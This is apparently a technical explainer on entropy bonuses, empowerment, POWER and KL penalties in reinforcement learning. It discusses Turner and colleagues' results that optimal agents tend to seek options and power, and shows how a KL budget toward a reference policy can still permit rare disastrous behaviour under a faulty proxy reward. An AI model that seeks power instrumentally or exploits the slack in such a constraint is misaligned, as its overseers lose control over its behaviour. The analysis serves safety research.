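A bonus in the loss can still change where an agent goes by affecting how much reward it earns. If the bonus keeps a robot's steps slightly random, walking along a ledge becomes more dangerous and earns less on average, so training may steer the robot away from the ledge. If the reward is always zero, this effect disappears, and the robot learns to choose uniformly among its available actions, including steps off the ledge.

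### The maximum occupancy principle

An entropy bonus is usually added to a reward, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues drop the reward. They propose the maximum occupancy principle, a theory of behaviour in animals and machines in which an agent's goal is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as it can. Under this theory, food matters only because a starved agent can't keep moving.

To turn the idea into a formula, they ask how much occupancy an agent gains from a transition, meaning an action together with the state that follows. They impose four conditions on the gain C:

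- It depends only on the probability p of the transition.
- It is larger for less probable transitions.
- Its derivative is continuous.
- The expected gain of a two-step path is the expected gain of the first step plus the expected gain of the second.

Only C(p) = −k log p, with k positive, meets all four conditions, and its average is entropy. The proof starts with two successive transitions of probability 1, which require C(1) = C(1) + C(1), so C(1) = 0. A transition of probability t followed by one of n equally likely transitions requires C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n). Differentiating this with respect to t, and using the continuity of the derivative, shows that tC′(t) is constant. Only a multiple of log t plus a constant has that property, and C(1) = 0 makes the added constant zero.

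The theorem's result depends almost entirely on additivity, the requirement that a path's gain equal the sum of the gains of its steps. The function C(p) = 1 − p is smooth and larger for rarer transitions, but it isn't additive. Two tosses of a fair coin produce a path of probability 1/4, with a gain of 0.75, while the separate tosses have gains of 0.5 each, which add up to 1. With C(p) = −log p, the gains do add up, because log 4 = log 2 + log 2. The theorem shows that someone who wants to maximise occupancy, and thinks occupancy should add up over time, has to use entropy, but it gives no reason to want occupancy.

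There is also a gap between the theorem and most of the simulations. The p in the theorem is the probability of the action times the probability of the next state given that action, so actions and states count equally. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then allow separate weights, and maximise

E[ Σ γ^t ( α H(A|s_t) + w H(S′|s_t,a_t) ) ].

The first entropy is the usual entropy bonus. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. In most of their simulations w is zero. This makes no difference when each action has only one possible result, because the second entropy is then zero. When results are uncertain, setting w to zero departs from the measure that the theorem singles out.

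### Why an agent without reward stays alive

An agent can never leave a terminal state, and in these simulations the only action available there is "do nothing". The entropy is therefore zero at every step, so the state's soft value is zero. Entropy over a finite set of actions is never negative, so no state can be worth less than a terminal state, and any state that offers a choice is worth more.

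The value of staying alive depends on the discount factor. With nine actions at every step, γ = 0.99 and α = 1, an agent that never dies can collect a total discounted entropy bonus of log 9/(1 − 0.99), or about 220 nats. A 1 per cent risk of dying reduces that by about 2.2 nats in expectation, which is the most the agent can get from one step of random action. So when random movement is even slightly dangerous, the agent does better to stop moving randomly for a while.

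This happens in the first simulation, a grid of four connected rooms with food in a corner of each. The agent can move in eight directions or stay put, except where walls remove some of these actions. It uses one unit of energy per step and dies at zero. Over episodes of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent wandered through all four rooms, and it visited every location unless the food provided very little energy. When its energy ran low, it walked to the food with almost no variation. A random walker died before visiting much of the grid.

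Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also built a comparison agent that earned a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive. To make it less predictable, they had it take a random action a fixed fraction of the time, tuned so that it lived about as long as the occupancy agent. In the four rooms, that fraction was 45 per cent. The comparison agent spent most of its time around one food source.

In the second simulation, a mouse shares a grid with a cat that tends to move towards it. The mouse has a home that the cat can't enter, but the only food is outside, and an obstacle stands in the middle of the grid. The occupancy mouse often led the cat around the obstacle, then went for the unguarded food, circling clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. The comparison mouse also circled, but up to 90 per cent of its circuits were clockwise. The occupancy mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of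 energy, but risked passing near the cat when it was close to starving.

The third simulation is a standard control problem, a cart with a pole hinged on top. The run ends if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The comparison agent kept the pole nearly upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side across much of the permitted range, a behaviour Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as dancing.

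They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, using *Soft Actor-Critic* with every reward set to zero. The robot "died" if its body dropped too low or rose too high. It learned to stay on its feet, walk, jump and spin, while the comparison robots spent long periods hardly moving. When they added an energy store and a distant food source, the robot went straight to the food and then began to roam. The actions here are continuous forces, for which entropy can be negative, so the argument that no state is worse than death doesn't hold in general. The robot still learned to avoid death because it could stay upright while acting quite randomly.

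The first three problems were small enough for Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues to solve numerically from a complete description of the environment, so the behaviour comes from the objective rather than an accident of training. But the comparisons don't isolate the effect of having no reward. The comparison agent acted just as randomly beside a cat as beside food, whereas the occupancy agent reserved random actions for safe moments. An agent that earned reward for survival and had an entropy bonus in its return would also reserve them for safe moments.

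In a test of a closely related objective, which replaced the entropy with a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy, the agent became a random walker and soon died, because under that penalty being dead scores as well as anything else.

### Rewarding an unpredictable world

Raising w makes the agent seek randomness that it doesn't cause. In one version of the four rooms, every action in one room led to a random neighbouring location. Agents with a higher w spent more time there. Agents with a higher γ spent less, because it is hard to find food in a room where they can't control their movement. The cart and the legged robot showed a similar trade-off when half of their track or arena was noisy. With w at zero, they tended to avoid noise that could make them fall, but with a larger w they spent more time in the noisy half.

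In another simulation, the agent has a pet that moves at random and a lever that opens and closes a fence. With w = 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, since using the lever is just one more action to vary. With w equal to α, it left the fence open nearly always, and the pet roamed the whole arena. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. That seems to overstate it, because the pet's position is part of the state, so freeing the pet makes the next state harder to predict. The agent would also open the fence for a loose ball blown around by a strong wind.

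In these terms, w multiplies the unpredictability of the environment rather than that of the agent, so they are not policy-level terms in the sense used so far. But they bear on an objection to the whole explanation of survival.

### Is death really a state with no entropy?

Kiefer (2025) objects in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that the simulated agents avoid death only because someone modelled death as a state in which nothing ever happens. When a real organism dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down, and the entropy of the whole system increases. An agent that wanted entropy and had no prior distinction between itself and the world ought to find death attractive.

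In the four-room grid, a living agent earns at most log 9, or 2.2 nats, per step. Suppose that after the agent died, the world moved at random among 100 equally likely configurations. With w = 1, the dead agent would earn log 100, or 4.6 nats, per step, so its best plan would be to die early.

The objection is weaker when w = 0, because a dead agent chooses no actions, even if its remains keep moving. But someone still has to decide which events count as the agent's actions. Kiefer argues that this division into actions and states is a hidden constraint that plays the same role as a survival instinct in other theories.

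On this view, several theories of motivation without external reward describe agents that maximise entropy under some constraint. One is active inference, in which an agent acts so that its observations fit its own model of the world, including the conditions it needs to survive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argued that such agents settle into deterministic behaviour. Kiefer replies that agents in full versions of the theory also maximise the entropy of their policies, so the main difference is whether the constraint is explicit. He doesn't count the simulations as evidence on this point, because the simulated agents always see the complete state, and active inference is largely about acting on incomplete information.

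### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment is an older attempt to measure how many options a state offers. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the most information that an agent's next n actions can carry about what it will observe after them. As a formula it is

max I(A; O) = max [ H(O) − H(O|A) ],

where A is the sequence of actions, O is the later observation, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing A. A state scores well if the agent can bring about many different results and can also predict which action brings about which. If every action has a certain result and the agent sees the full state, empowerment is the log of the number of different states it can reach in exactly n steps.

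POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the paper whose 2021 version contains the shuffling theorems described earlier. It measures how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[ V_R(s) − R(s) ].

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and V_R(s) is the optimal value of s under R, with no entropy bonus. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

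Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward for being stuck there. A state from which the agent can move to either of two rooms and stay has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. With three rooms, it is 3/4. Each additional room raises POWER by less, and POWER never exceeds 1.

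Three simple situations separate the measures. In the last two, the agent stays in whichever room it reaches and has one action per step.

| Situation | Action-path entropy over three steps | POWER | Empowerment over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, none of which does anything | 4.16 nats | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two buttons, each leading to a different room | 0.69 nats | 2/3 | 0.69 nats |
| One button, leading to one of four rooms at random | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

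Path entropy counts the agent's actions whether or not they matter, which is also why duplicated actions raise it. The other two measures count effects. Turner and colleagues identify an agent's options with the different patterns of state visits it can produce, and their results ignore any pattern that isn't uniquely best under some reward function. If the agent could stay in either of two rooms, moving back and forth between them is one such pattern, because staying in the better room is always at least as good. Path entropy counts going back and forth as much as any other sequence.

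Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for depending on an arbitrary n. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment alternates between odd and even n. In another, two states have the same empowerment for every n, although only one lets the agent choose an early destination and a later one independently. POWER also has an awkward implication, which is that anyone at a ticket counter has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore sketch a version that averages over the policies an agent can actually find.

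Empowerment and POWER both describe what an agent could do from a state, so an agent can score highly on them without doing any of it, whereas it has to act unpredictably to collect path entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran agents that always headed for the most empowered state nearby, and these agents stayed close to states with many options. In the four rooms, such an agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, it held the pole upright, since a balanced pole can fall either way at a touch. The comparison with the occupancy agent isn't quite even, because that agent maximised a sum over its whole future while these went for the best state within reach. But empowerment doesn't add up step by step, so there is no simple way to give them the same kind of objective.

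### Wanting options and needing them

An agent with an entropy bonus in its return prefers to have options because its objective rewards them directly. Turner's results concern an instrumental preference, in which an agent keeps its options open because that helps it achieve some other goal. The two preferences can produce the same behaviour. For example, Pac-Man stays away from the ghosts under most of the reward functions that Turner and colleagues consider, and it would also do so with an entropy bonus and no other reward.

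In the left/right example, an entropy bonus and random rewards can produce the same number. If the reward on the left is removed, leaving one unrewarded sequence on the left and 64 on the right, an agent with only an entropy bonus goes right with probability 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent of the time. If the bonus is removed instead, and each of the 65 sequences ends in a different place with its own independent random reward, the best place is on the right for 64 out of 65 draws of the rewards. About 98.5 per cent of agents then go right every time and the rest never do, whereas each agent with the entropy bonus sometimes goes left and sometimes right.

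If all 64 sequences on the right end in the same place, the entropy-seeking agent still goes right 64 times in 65. But going right is now best for only half of the possible rewards, because each side has only one place to end.

Instrumental preferences are also less dependable. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of their randomly drawn reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. In the original left/right example, an agent that maximizes only reward always goes left and gives up all 64 sequences, because none of them leads to reward.

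The formula gives the size of the built-in preference. At α = 0.5, the 64 sequences are worth 2.08 units of reward to the agent, whatever else it is trying to do, and halving α halves that value. The preference also persists after a task is finished. A robot rewarded only for delivering a parcel has no further use for open doors after the delivery, but a robot with an entropy bonus in its return keeps earning the bonus from them for as long as it runs.

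## When does the preference for options lead an agent away from its task?

An entropy bonus leads an agent away from its task when the bonus it can collect elsewhere exceeds the reward it gives up. The extra options needn't be useful, as with the four buttons that did nothing.

### Actions that do the same thing

*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) describes a state with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. If there is no reward and the next states are equally valuable, an agent with an entropy bonus reaches the shared state two-thirds of the time. The duplicate action also raises the bonus for this choice from α log 2 (0.69α) to α log 3 (1.10α), although the agent can still reach only the same two states.

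Duplicates matter more when the agent can use them repeatedly. Suppose two rooms let an agent do the same two things at each step, but one has a spare button that duplicates one of them. Over three steps, the plain room offers 8 action sequences and the other offers 27. An agent with only an entropy bonus therefore picks the room with the spare button 77 per cent of the time (27/35). At α = 0.5, being in that room is worth an extra 0.61 units of reward to the agent.

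Baram and colleagues tested the effect in a grid of four rooms. The agent started in the bottom right corner and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the top left corner within 100 steps. They added copies of the action "Right". With 35 copies, an agent that chooses uniformly goes right 92 per cent of the time and tries to go left fewer than three times per episode. As the number of copies grew, *Soft Actor-Critic* (SAC) stopped reaching the goal and stayed near its starting corner.

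### Counting destinations

Their remedy is to reward transition entropy, which measures how spread out the next state is under the agent's policy. It is the average, over the agent's actions, of

H(S′|s,a) + KL(P(·|s,a)‖P(·|s,π)),

where P(·|s,a) is the distribution of the next state after action a, and P(·|s,π) is its distribution before the agent has chosen. The first term is the environment's own randomness, which Baram and colleagues leave out because it is undesirable to seek when controlling something. The second is large when an action leads somewhere the agent's other actions usually don't. Its average is the mutual information between the action and the next state, the quantity that one-step empowerment maximises.

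When the result of every action is certain, the bonus for an action becomes −log of the total probability of all actions with the same result. In the three-action example, under a uniform policy, the bonus for each duplicate drops from 1.10 to 0.41, while the bonus for the third action stays at 1.10. The agent does best by going to each destination half the time, however it divides its choices between the duplicates.

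To estimate the bonus, Baram and colleagues train a network to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it. Actions that the network can't distinguish count as near-duplicates. SAC with this bonus reached the goal in the four rooms despite the copies. In simulated robot tasks, it did much better than ordinary SAC when rewards were sparse, but about the same when the robot earned reward for every bit of progress. They also report gains on Atari games, but these are weaker evidence about entropy bonuses, because the algorithm they used there has no entropy bonus. They modified it to learn about all equivalent actions at once.

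Transition entropy covers only one step ahead, and it depends on how the designer describes the state. If each copy of "Right" left a different mark on the wall, and the state included the marks, every copy would again count as a separate option.

### A narrow route to the reward

An agent can also go wrong when its actions have different consequences, if success requires precision and failure doesn't. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The discount factor is 0.99 and α is 1.

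An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state and picks a number near zero. The entropy of a continuous action uses an integral in place of the sum, so spreading probability evenly over an interval of width w gives an entropy of log w, which is negative when w is below 1. In the good state the agent has to stay within an interval of width 0.2, so with the bonus the state's value is 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61. In the bad state it can use the full width of 2, so the value is −1 + log 2 = −0.31. After discounting, the values are −0.603 and −0.304, so the agent prefers the bad state.

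The preference is fairly mild in the exact solution, which goes to the bad state about 57 per cent of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on the problem, it went there almost every time. Part of the gap is probably because SAC chose its first number from a single bell-shaped distribution, which can't reproduce the exact solution's nearly even split. Training centred that distribution on the bad half. PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

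### Adding the trap to any task

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example in what they call an entropy bifurcation extension. They start with any task that has continuous actions and pick a state s. Between s and each state s′ that can follow it, they insert an intermediate state. There, one interval of actions leads on to s′ and another leads to a new dead end. If the intervals have widths w₁ and w₂, and lead to values Q₁ and Q₂, the intermediate state has soft value

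α log( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) ).

Widening the dead-end interval raises this value, and narrowing the other interval lowers it. Neither change affects what a reward maximiser would do, as long as the dead end gives less reward than going on. A small reward for passing through the intermediate state offsets the discounting caused by the extra step.

According to their theorem, choosing these widths and rewards can make the soft-optimal policy at s follow any distribution over actions, without changing the policy at the task's other states. Doing this at every state can make the soft-optimal policy earn as little as the worst policy in the original task, while the best ordinary policy earns as much as before.

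"Any distribution" seems too strong, though. The construction only changes what happens after an action, so two actions with the same reward and the same possible next states will always be equally likely. It can still control how often the agent goes to each next state, which is enough to lead the agent far from its task. We also can't infer from the theorem how often real tasks contain such traps.

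### Cars, quadrotors and robots

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on six simulated control tasks to see whether the effect matters in practice. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and walking a four-legged robot, but better at balancing a two-link arm, hopping on one leg and getting round a wall. On the quadrotor, SAC learned well when simplified physics left it only thrust and pitch to control. When it had to set the speed of all four rotors, it failed every time, while PPO succeeded.

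SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so these scores alone don't show that the bonus caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second value network on SAC's own data, leaving out the entropy. In one situation, where the vehicle was about to leave its path, the network with entropy favoured an action that took it further off. The network without entropy gave its highest values to a small set of actions that braked and steered back, as PPO had learned to do.

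They then changed SAC so that it used the network without entropy in states where the two networks' outputs differed greatly. This mostly corrected the steering and the flying, which is the best evidence that the bonus had caused the failures. They don't propose the change as a practical algorithm, since it requires comparing the networks across the whole range of actions in each state. A more common method adjusts α automatically during training but uses the same α in every state. It helped on some of the three tasks where SAC had done poorly, but didn't beat PPO.

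The same distortion helped SAC on the other tasks. The hopping robot leaned further forward than its current reward estimates justified, and this risky move led it to a better way of hopping. In the wall task, the agent earned reward for approaching a goal behind a wall and lost 200 for hitting the wall. PPO moved in front of the wall and became steadily less random, so it stopped trying actions that would have taken it around. SAC kept trying those actions and got past the wall.

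### Episodes that run too long or end too soon

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) examine another problem in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, which arises when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent has a reason to delay reaching it as long as entropy is positive. This is the same incentive that kept the reward-free agents alive.

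Even a small entropy bonus can lead an agent away from its task. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that wanders at random forever collects a total discounted bonus of α log 4/(1 − 0.99), or about 139α. That exceeds an immediate reward of 1 once α is above 0.0072.

With continuous actions, the entropy bonus can be negative, which favors shorter episodes. An agent that has to keep each action within an interval of width 0.2 loses 1.61α per step, or 161α over 100 undiscounted steps. Unless the task reward outweighs this loss, the agent scores higher by ending the episode early, for example by falling over.

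Yu and colleagues recommend two changes to SAC. The first subtracts the average entropy from the bonus, so a step with average entropy gets no bonus. The agent still favors states with above-average entropy, but it no longer gains from prolonging the episode. The second removes entropy from the estimate of future value and keeps it only when updating the current choice. This is essentially the bonus in the loss from the previous section, and it removes the direct preference for future options. They report that this second version performed as well as ordinary SAC or better.

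Choe and Kim (2025) keep the bonus in the return but handle it separately. In *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, they train one estimator for future reward and another for future entropy, each with its own discount factor. They tested this on a small grid where the shortest route to the goal takes 10 steps:

| Weight of the entropy bonus | Bonus simply added to the reward | Separate estimate, entropy discount 0.99 | Separate estimate, entropy discount 0.9 |
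|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 10.0 steps | 10.2 steps | 10.1 steps |
| 0.003 | 147.6 steps | 10.9 steps | 10.7 steps |
| 0.004 | 205.6 steps | 252.2 steps | 11.8 steps |

Estimating entropy separately made learning less sensitive to the entropy weight, but at the highest weight the agent still wandered unless the entropy discount factor was also lower. This makes sense because the discount factor sets how far ahead the agent values having options. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the maximum discounted total entropy by a factor of ten. At zero, only the entropy of the current choice would count, as it does with an entropy bonus in the loss.

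They also trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on 100 new levels. With an entropy discount of 0.8, the method scored 0.54 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.42 for PPO with its usual entropy bonus in the loss. A version of SAC for discrete actions scored 0.11. It got reasonable scores only in games where surviving longer earns more points, as we'd expect if it was prolonging episodes to collect more entropy.

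### Rewarding variety in the states visited

To encourage exploration, a designer could reward an agent for the variety of places it visits over many steps. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026), in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, give the agent a bonus at each step for the entropy of the states and actions it will visit afterwards, with nearer steps counting more. The designer can also measure the entropy of only certain features of those states and actions, such as the agent's position, so that turning on the spot does not increase the bonus.

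Earlier methods rewarded the entropy of states across all of an agent's runs. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose one of two rooms and then stays there. Across many runs it visits the rooms equally often, so the entropy is log 2. Once it has chosen, though, its future contains only one room and has an entropy of zero. The new bonus rewards the entropy of that future, so it encourages the agent to visit both rooms in the same run. Bolland and colleagues prove that the average of their bonus is a lower bound on the entropy across runs, up to an error that disappears when the starting point no longer matters.

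They compared both kinds of state entropy with ordinary action entropy in several mazes. With no task reward, the three methods covered the easier mazes about equally well across runs, often because the agent started in a random place anyway. In the harder mazes, action entropy did worst. The new bonus generally gave the best coverage within single runs, while the older one did slightly better across runs.

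But with an added reward for reaching a goal, better exploration didn't produce significantly higher final returns, although it sometimes sped up learning. Both state-based methods also needed some action entropy to keep training stable, even though action entropy was a poor way to seek variety in these mazes. A bonus for visiting many places can still conflict with a task that requires staying in one place.

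### The case for robustness

The strongest theoretical argument for accepting these problems is that randomness can protect an agent when its environment changes. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained simulated robots to push a puck to a target, then placed an obstacle in the way. The robot trained only for reward always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the one trained with an entropy bonus used many routes, some of which still worked.

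They prove a guarantee for changed rewards that resembles the imagined opponent described earlier, and extend it to changes in how the environment responds to actions. An opponent may now alter the probabilities of the next states, within a limit. If an agent maximises entropy together with the pessimistic reward

(1/T) log r(s,a) + H(S′|s,a),

where T is the number of steps and the original reward r is always positive, its score determines a minimum for its reward in the worst environment the opponent can choose. The logarithm makes low rewards count heavily. Falling from 1 to 0.01 costs 0.99 in ordinary reward, but 4.6 before the division by T. The second term rewards the agent for going where the environment is already random.

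The opponent's limit is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, so the guarantee covers a wider range of changes when the policy is more random, but the policy may still do badly under them. A uniformly random policy has the widest range, but it may earn so little to begin with that the guarantee is worthless. The pessimistic reward also differs from the one a designer would normally use, and Eysenbach and Levine stress that the agent isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Calculating the pessimistic reward can also require a good model of the environment.

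An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that for any set of possible reward functions, there is some reward for which an entropy-seeking agent learns a policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. The proof takes such a policy π* and sets the reward to log π*(a|s). But the same construction works for any policy, robust or not, and it requires knowing the policy in advance. So the result shows that a designer could always choose a reward that cancels the harm done by the entropy bonus, but it doesn't help much in finding one.

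In Choe and Kim's video game experiments, agents with a higher entropy weight did about as well or worse on the training levels but better on new ones. But Yu and colleagues report that SAC was just as robust when the bonus affected only the current choice. If that holds generally, agents can get much of the benefit without preferring states that offer more options.

### Lowering the weight

Some of these failures disappear as α goes to zero. Write J for a policy's expected reward and H for its total expected entropy. The policy with the highest J + αH scores at least as well on this sum as the policy with the highest reward, so

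J(best for reward) − J(best with bonus) ≤ α [ H(best with bonus) − H(best for reward) ].

With k actions and T steps, the agent loses at most αT log k in reward. For four actions and 100 steps, that is 1.39 units at α = 0.01 and 0.14 at α = 0.001. Lowering α therefore weakens the agent's incentive to favor duplicate actions or prolong an episode, though α may have to be very small on long tasks.

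The same happens with continuous actions in the example from Zhang and colleagues. Under the exact solution, the agent chooses the good state more often than the bad one once α is below 2/log 10, or about 0.87. It goes to the bad state 16 per cent of the time at α = 0.5 and about one time in 2,000 at α = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues point out that shrinking the rewards along with α brings the problem back. Raising the bad state's reward close enough to 1 also brings it back, but then the agent loses little by going there.

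Other failures come from how the agent learns, and a smaller α may not fix them. In the four rooms with copies of "Right", an agent that has never reached the goal has only entropy to maximise. Multiplying every entropy bonus by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so this agent behaves the same at α = 0.001 as at α = 1. Lowering α helps only after the agent has found some reward.

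An agent can also misjudge a state because it doesn't yet know how to behave there. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an agent that picks its second number uniformly at random earns −17.9 on average in the good state, against −1 in the bad one. Until it learns to be precise, even an agent that cares only about reward is sensible to avoid the good state. A large α makes this problem worse by keeping the agent's later choices random, which can happen even with a bonus in the loss.

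Setting α to zero from the start can also fail, as PPO did at the wall. A common compromise is to start with a high α for exploration and lower it during training. This works if the agent finds the reward while α is high and is still random enough to improve on its first solution as α falls. Lowering α also makes the agent somewhat less robust to changes in the environment, since Eysenbach and Levine found that robustness requires a relatively large α.

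## How does a KL penalty toward a reference policy limit optimisation?

A KL penalty limits optimisation by lowering the agent's score when it does something more often than the reference policy does. The penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, so it rises slowly even for behaviour that the reference almost never shows. Unlike an entropy bonus, it doesn't reward the agent for reaching states with many available actions.

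### The soft value under a KL penalty

The derivation follows the one for the entropy bonus, except that Q(s,a) now includes the KL penalties the agent will pay later. In state s the agent maximises

Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − β KL(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s)).

The best policy tilts the reference by exp(Q(s,a)/β), and its score is the soft value,

V(s) = β log Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β).

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas in an imitation learning algorithm that works backwards from the last step.

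The formula differs from the entropy version only in the weights π0(a|s). Because these weights sum to 1, V is a kind of average of the Q values, never below the reference's average Q and never above the best Q. For example, if one of four actions at the last step gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, then with β = 0.5 and a uniform reference, V is 0.48, between the reference's average of 0.25 and the maximum of 1. With an entropy bonus of the same weight, V would be 1.17, which is more than the reward for any action.

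If there is no reward, Q is zero at the last step, so V is β log 1, which is also zero. The same holds for each earlier step, working back to the start. Every state therefore has a value of zero, however many actions it offers, and the agent does best by copying the reference.

An identity from the first section shows where the pull toward options went. In a state with k(s) actions,

H(π) = log k(s) − KL(π‖uniform).

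An entropy bonus of weight α is therefore a KL penalty toward the uniform policy plus a reward of α log k(s) for each visit to a state with k(s) actions. This reward is the only reason the bonus pulls the policy toward states with more actions. In the left/right example with α = 0.5, it came to a total of 2.08 for the three steps on the right, which had four actions each.

With a KL penalty toward a uniform reference and β = 0.5, those three steps have a value of 0. The agent compares 1 on the left with 0 on the right and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12, instead of 0.90. An entropy bonus in the loss gave the same probability only because no later reward in this example requires deviating from the reference policy.

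Suppose there is also a reward of 2 on the right, at the end of one particular sequence of three actions. A reward maximiser would go and get it. The reference finds that sequence only one time in 64, so at the first step the penalised agent values the right at

0.5 log(63/64 + e⁴/64) = 0.30,

and still goes left 80 per cent of the time. In general, if every action has a certain result and there is no discounting, V(s) is β log of the average of exp(R/β), where R is the total reward of a run that follows the reference from s. The entropy bonus counted action sequences, whereas the KL penalty asks how often the reference would stumble on the good ones.

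### Copies of an action

If a designer adds copies of an action and divides its reference probability among them, neither V nor the agent's behaviour changes. The copies have the same Q, so their terms in the sum for V add up to the original term, and their probabilities under π* add up to the original probability. In the three-action example from Baram and colleagues, an agent without reward reaches each destination equally often if the reference gives the two duplicates a quarter each and the third action a half.

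This depends on the reference. If the reference is uniform over all three actions, the agent reaches the shared destination two-thirds of the time, as it did with an entropy bonus. Under a KL penalty, useless actions can even make a state less attractive. With an entropy bonus, adding 396 actions that earn nothing to the earlier state, where one action in four earns 1, raises the state's value from 1.17 to 3.00. With a KL penalty toward a new uniform reference, adding them lowers the value from 0.48 to 0.008, because the reference now picks the rewarded action one time in 400. The designer still has to decide how to count actions, but does so when choosing the reference.

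### What a budget of nats buys

Instead of choosing β, the penalty per nat of KL divergence, a designer can set a maximum divergence, K. Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the best policy is still an exponential tilting of the reference, with β chosen so that the divergence equals K.

Suppose an event has probability p under the reference policy. The way to make it certain with the smallest KL divergence is to behave as the reference does in the runs where the event happens. This makes each of those runs 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/p) nats. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, ten nats are enough to guarantee something that the reference does about once in 22,000 runs.

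Making the event happen only a fraction q of the time costs at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If an event has probability q under the reference and p under the policy, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at least p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), because grouping runs by whether the event happened cannot increase a KL divergence. When q is much smaller than p, the first term dominates.

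| Probability under the reference | Cost of 10% | Cost of 50% | Cost of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 nats | 1.61 nats | 4.61 nats |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 nats | 6.21 nats | 13.82 nats |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.44 nats | 13.12 nats | 27.63 nats |

The first column of KL values is the worrying one for anyone who relies on a KL budget to prevent rare disasters. With a budget of one nat, the agent can cause an event about 9.5 per cent of the time even if the reference policy causes it only once in a million runs. To guarantee that the same budget keeps the chance of some disaster to at most 1 per cent, the designer needs a reference that causes it less than about once in 10⁴⁶ runs. This is a worst case, since the agent uses its budget to make the disaster more likely only if the proxy reward favours it, but guarding against a faulty proxy is the reason for having the budget.

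Events that are impossible under the reference policy stay impossible, as in a single choice. This gives little protection with language models because they normally compute token probabilities with a softmax function. Softmax gives every token some probability, so no text is strictly impossible.

### Total and per-step divergence

K here is the divergence over a whole run. The probability of a run is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities cancel when we divide the run's probability under π by its probability under π0, so the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The event bound therefore covers anything the agent's actions cause in the environment, including events nobody thought to describe.

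According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language-model training usually spreads the KL penalty across the tokens of a response, while the reward model's score typically arrives at the end. A small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a whole response. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens diverges by 10 nats in total, which is enough for the policy to always give a kind of response that the reference would give about once in 22,000 attempts.

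A limit on the average KL per step also lets the agent concentrate its divergence in a few steps. It could copy the reference for 999 steps and then use all 10 nats on one action that the reference almost never takes. The same average allows more total divergence in a longer run, so a limit that is strict for a short answer may be very loose for an agent that works for days.

### How much proxy reward a budget permits

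The budget also limits how far the agent can raise its average proxy reward U, provided U is light-tailed under the reference. The argument starts from the fact that no policy can score more than β log Z. Write μ for the average of U under the reference. For any policy and any β above zero,

gain in U ≤ β KL + β log E₀[exp((U − μ)/β)],

where E₀ is an average under the reference. U is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if log E₀[exp(t(U − μ))] is at most σ²t²/2 for every t, which means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Setting t = 1/β gives

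gain in U ≤ β KL + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every β, and the right side is smallest at β = σ/√(2 KL), so

gain in U ≤ σ√(2 KL).

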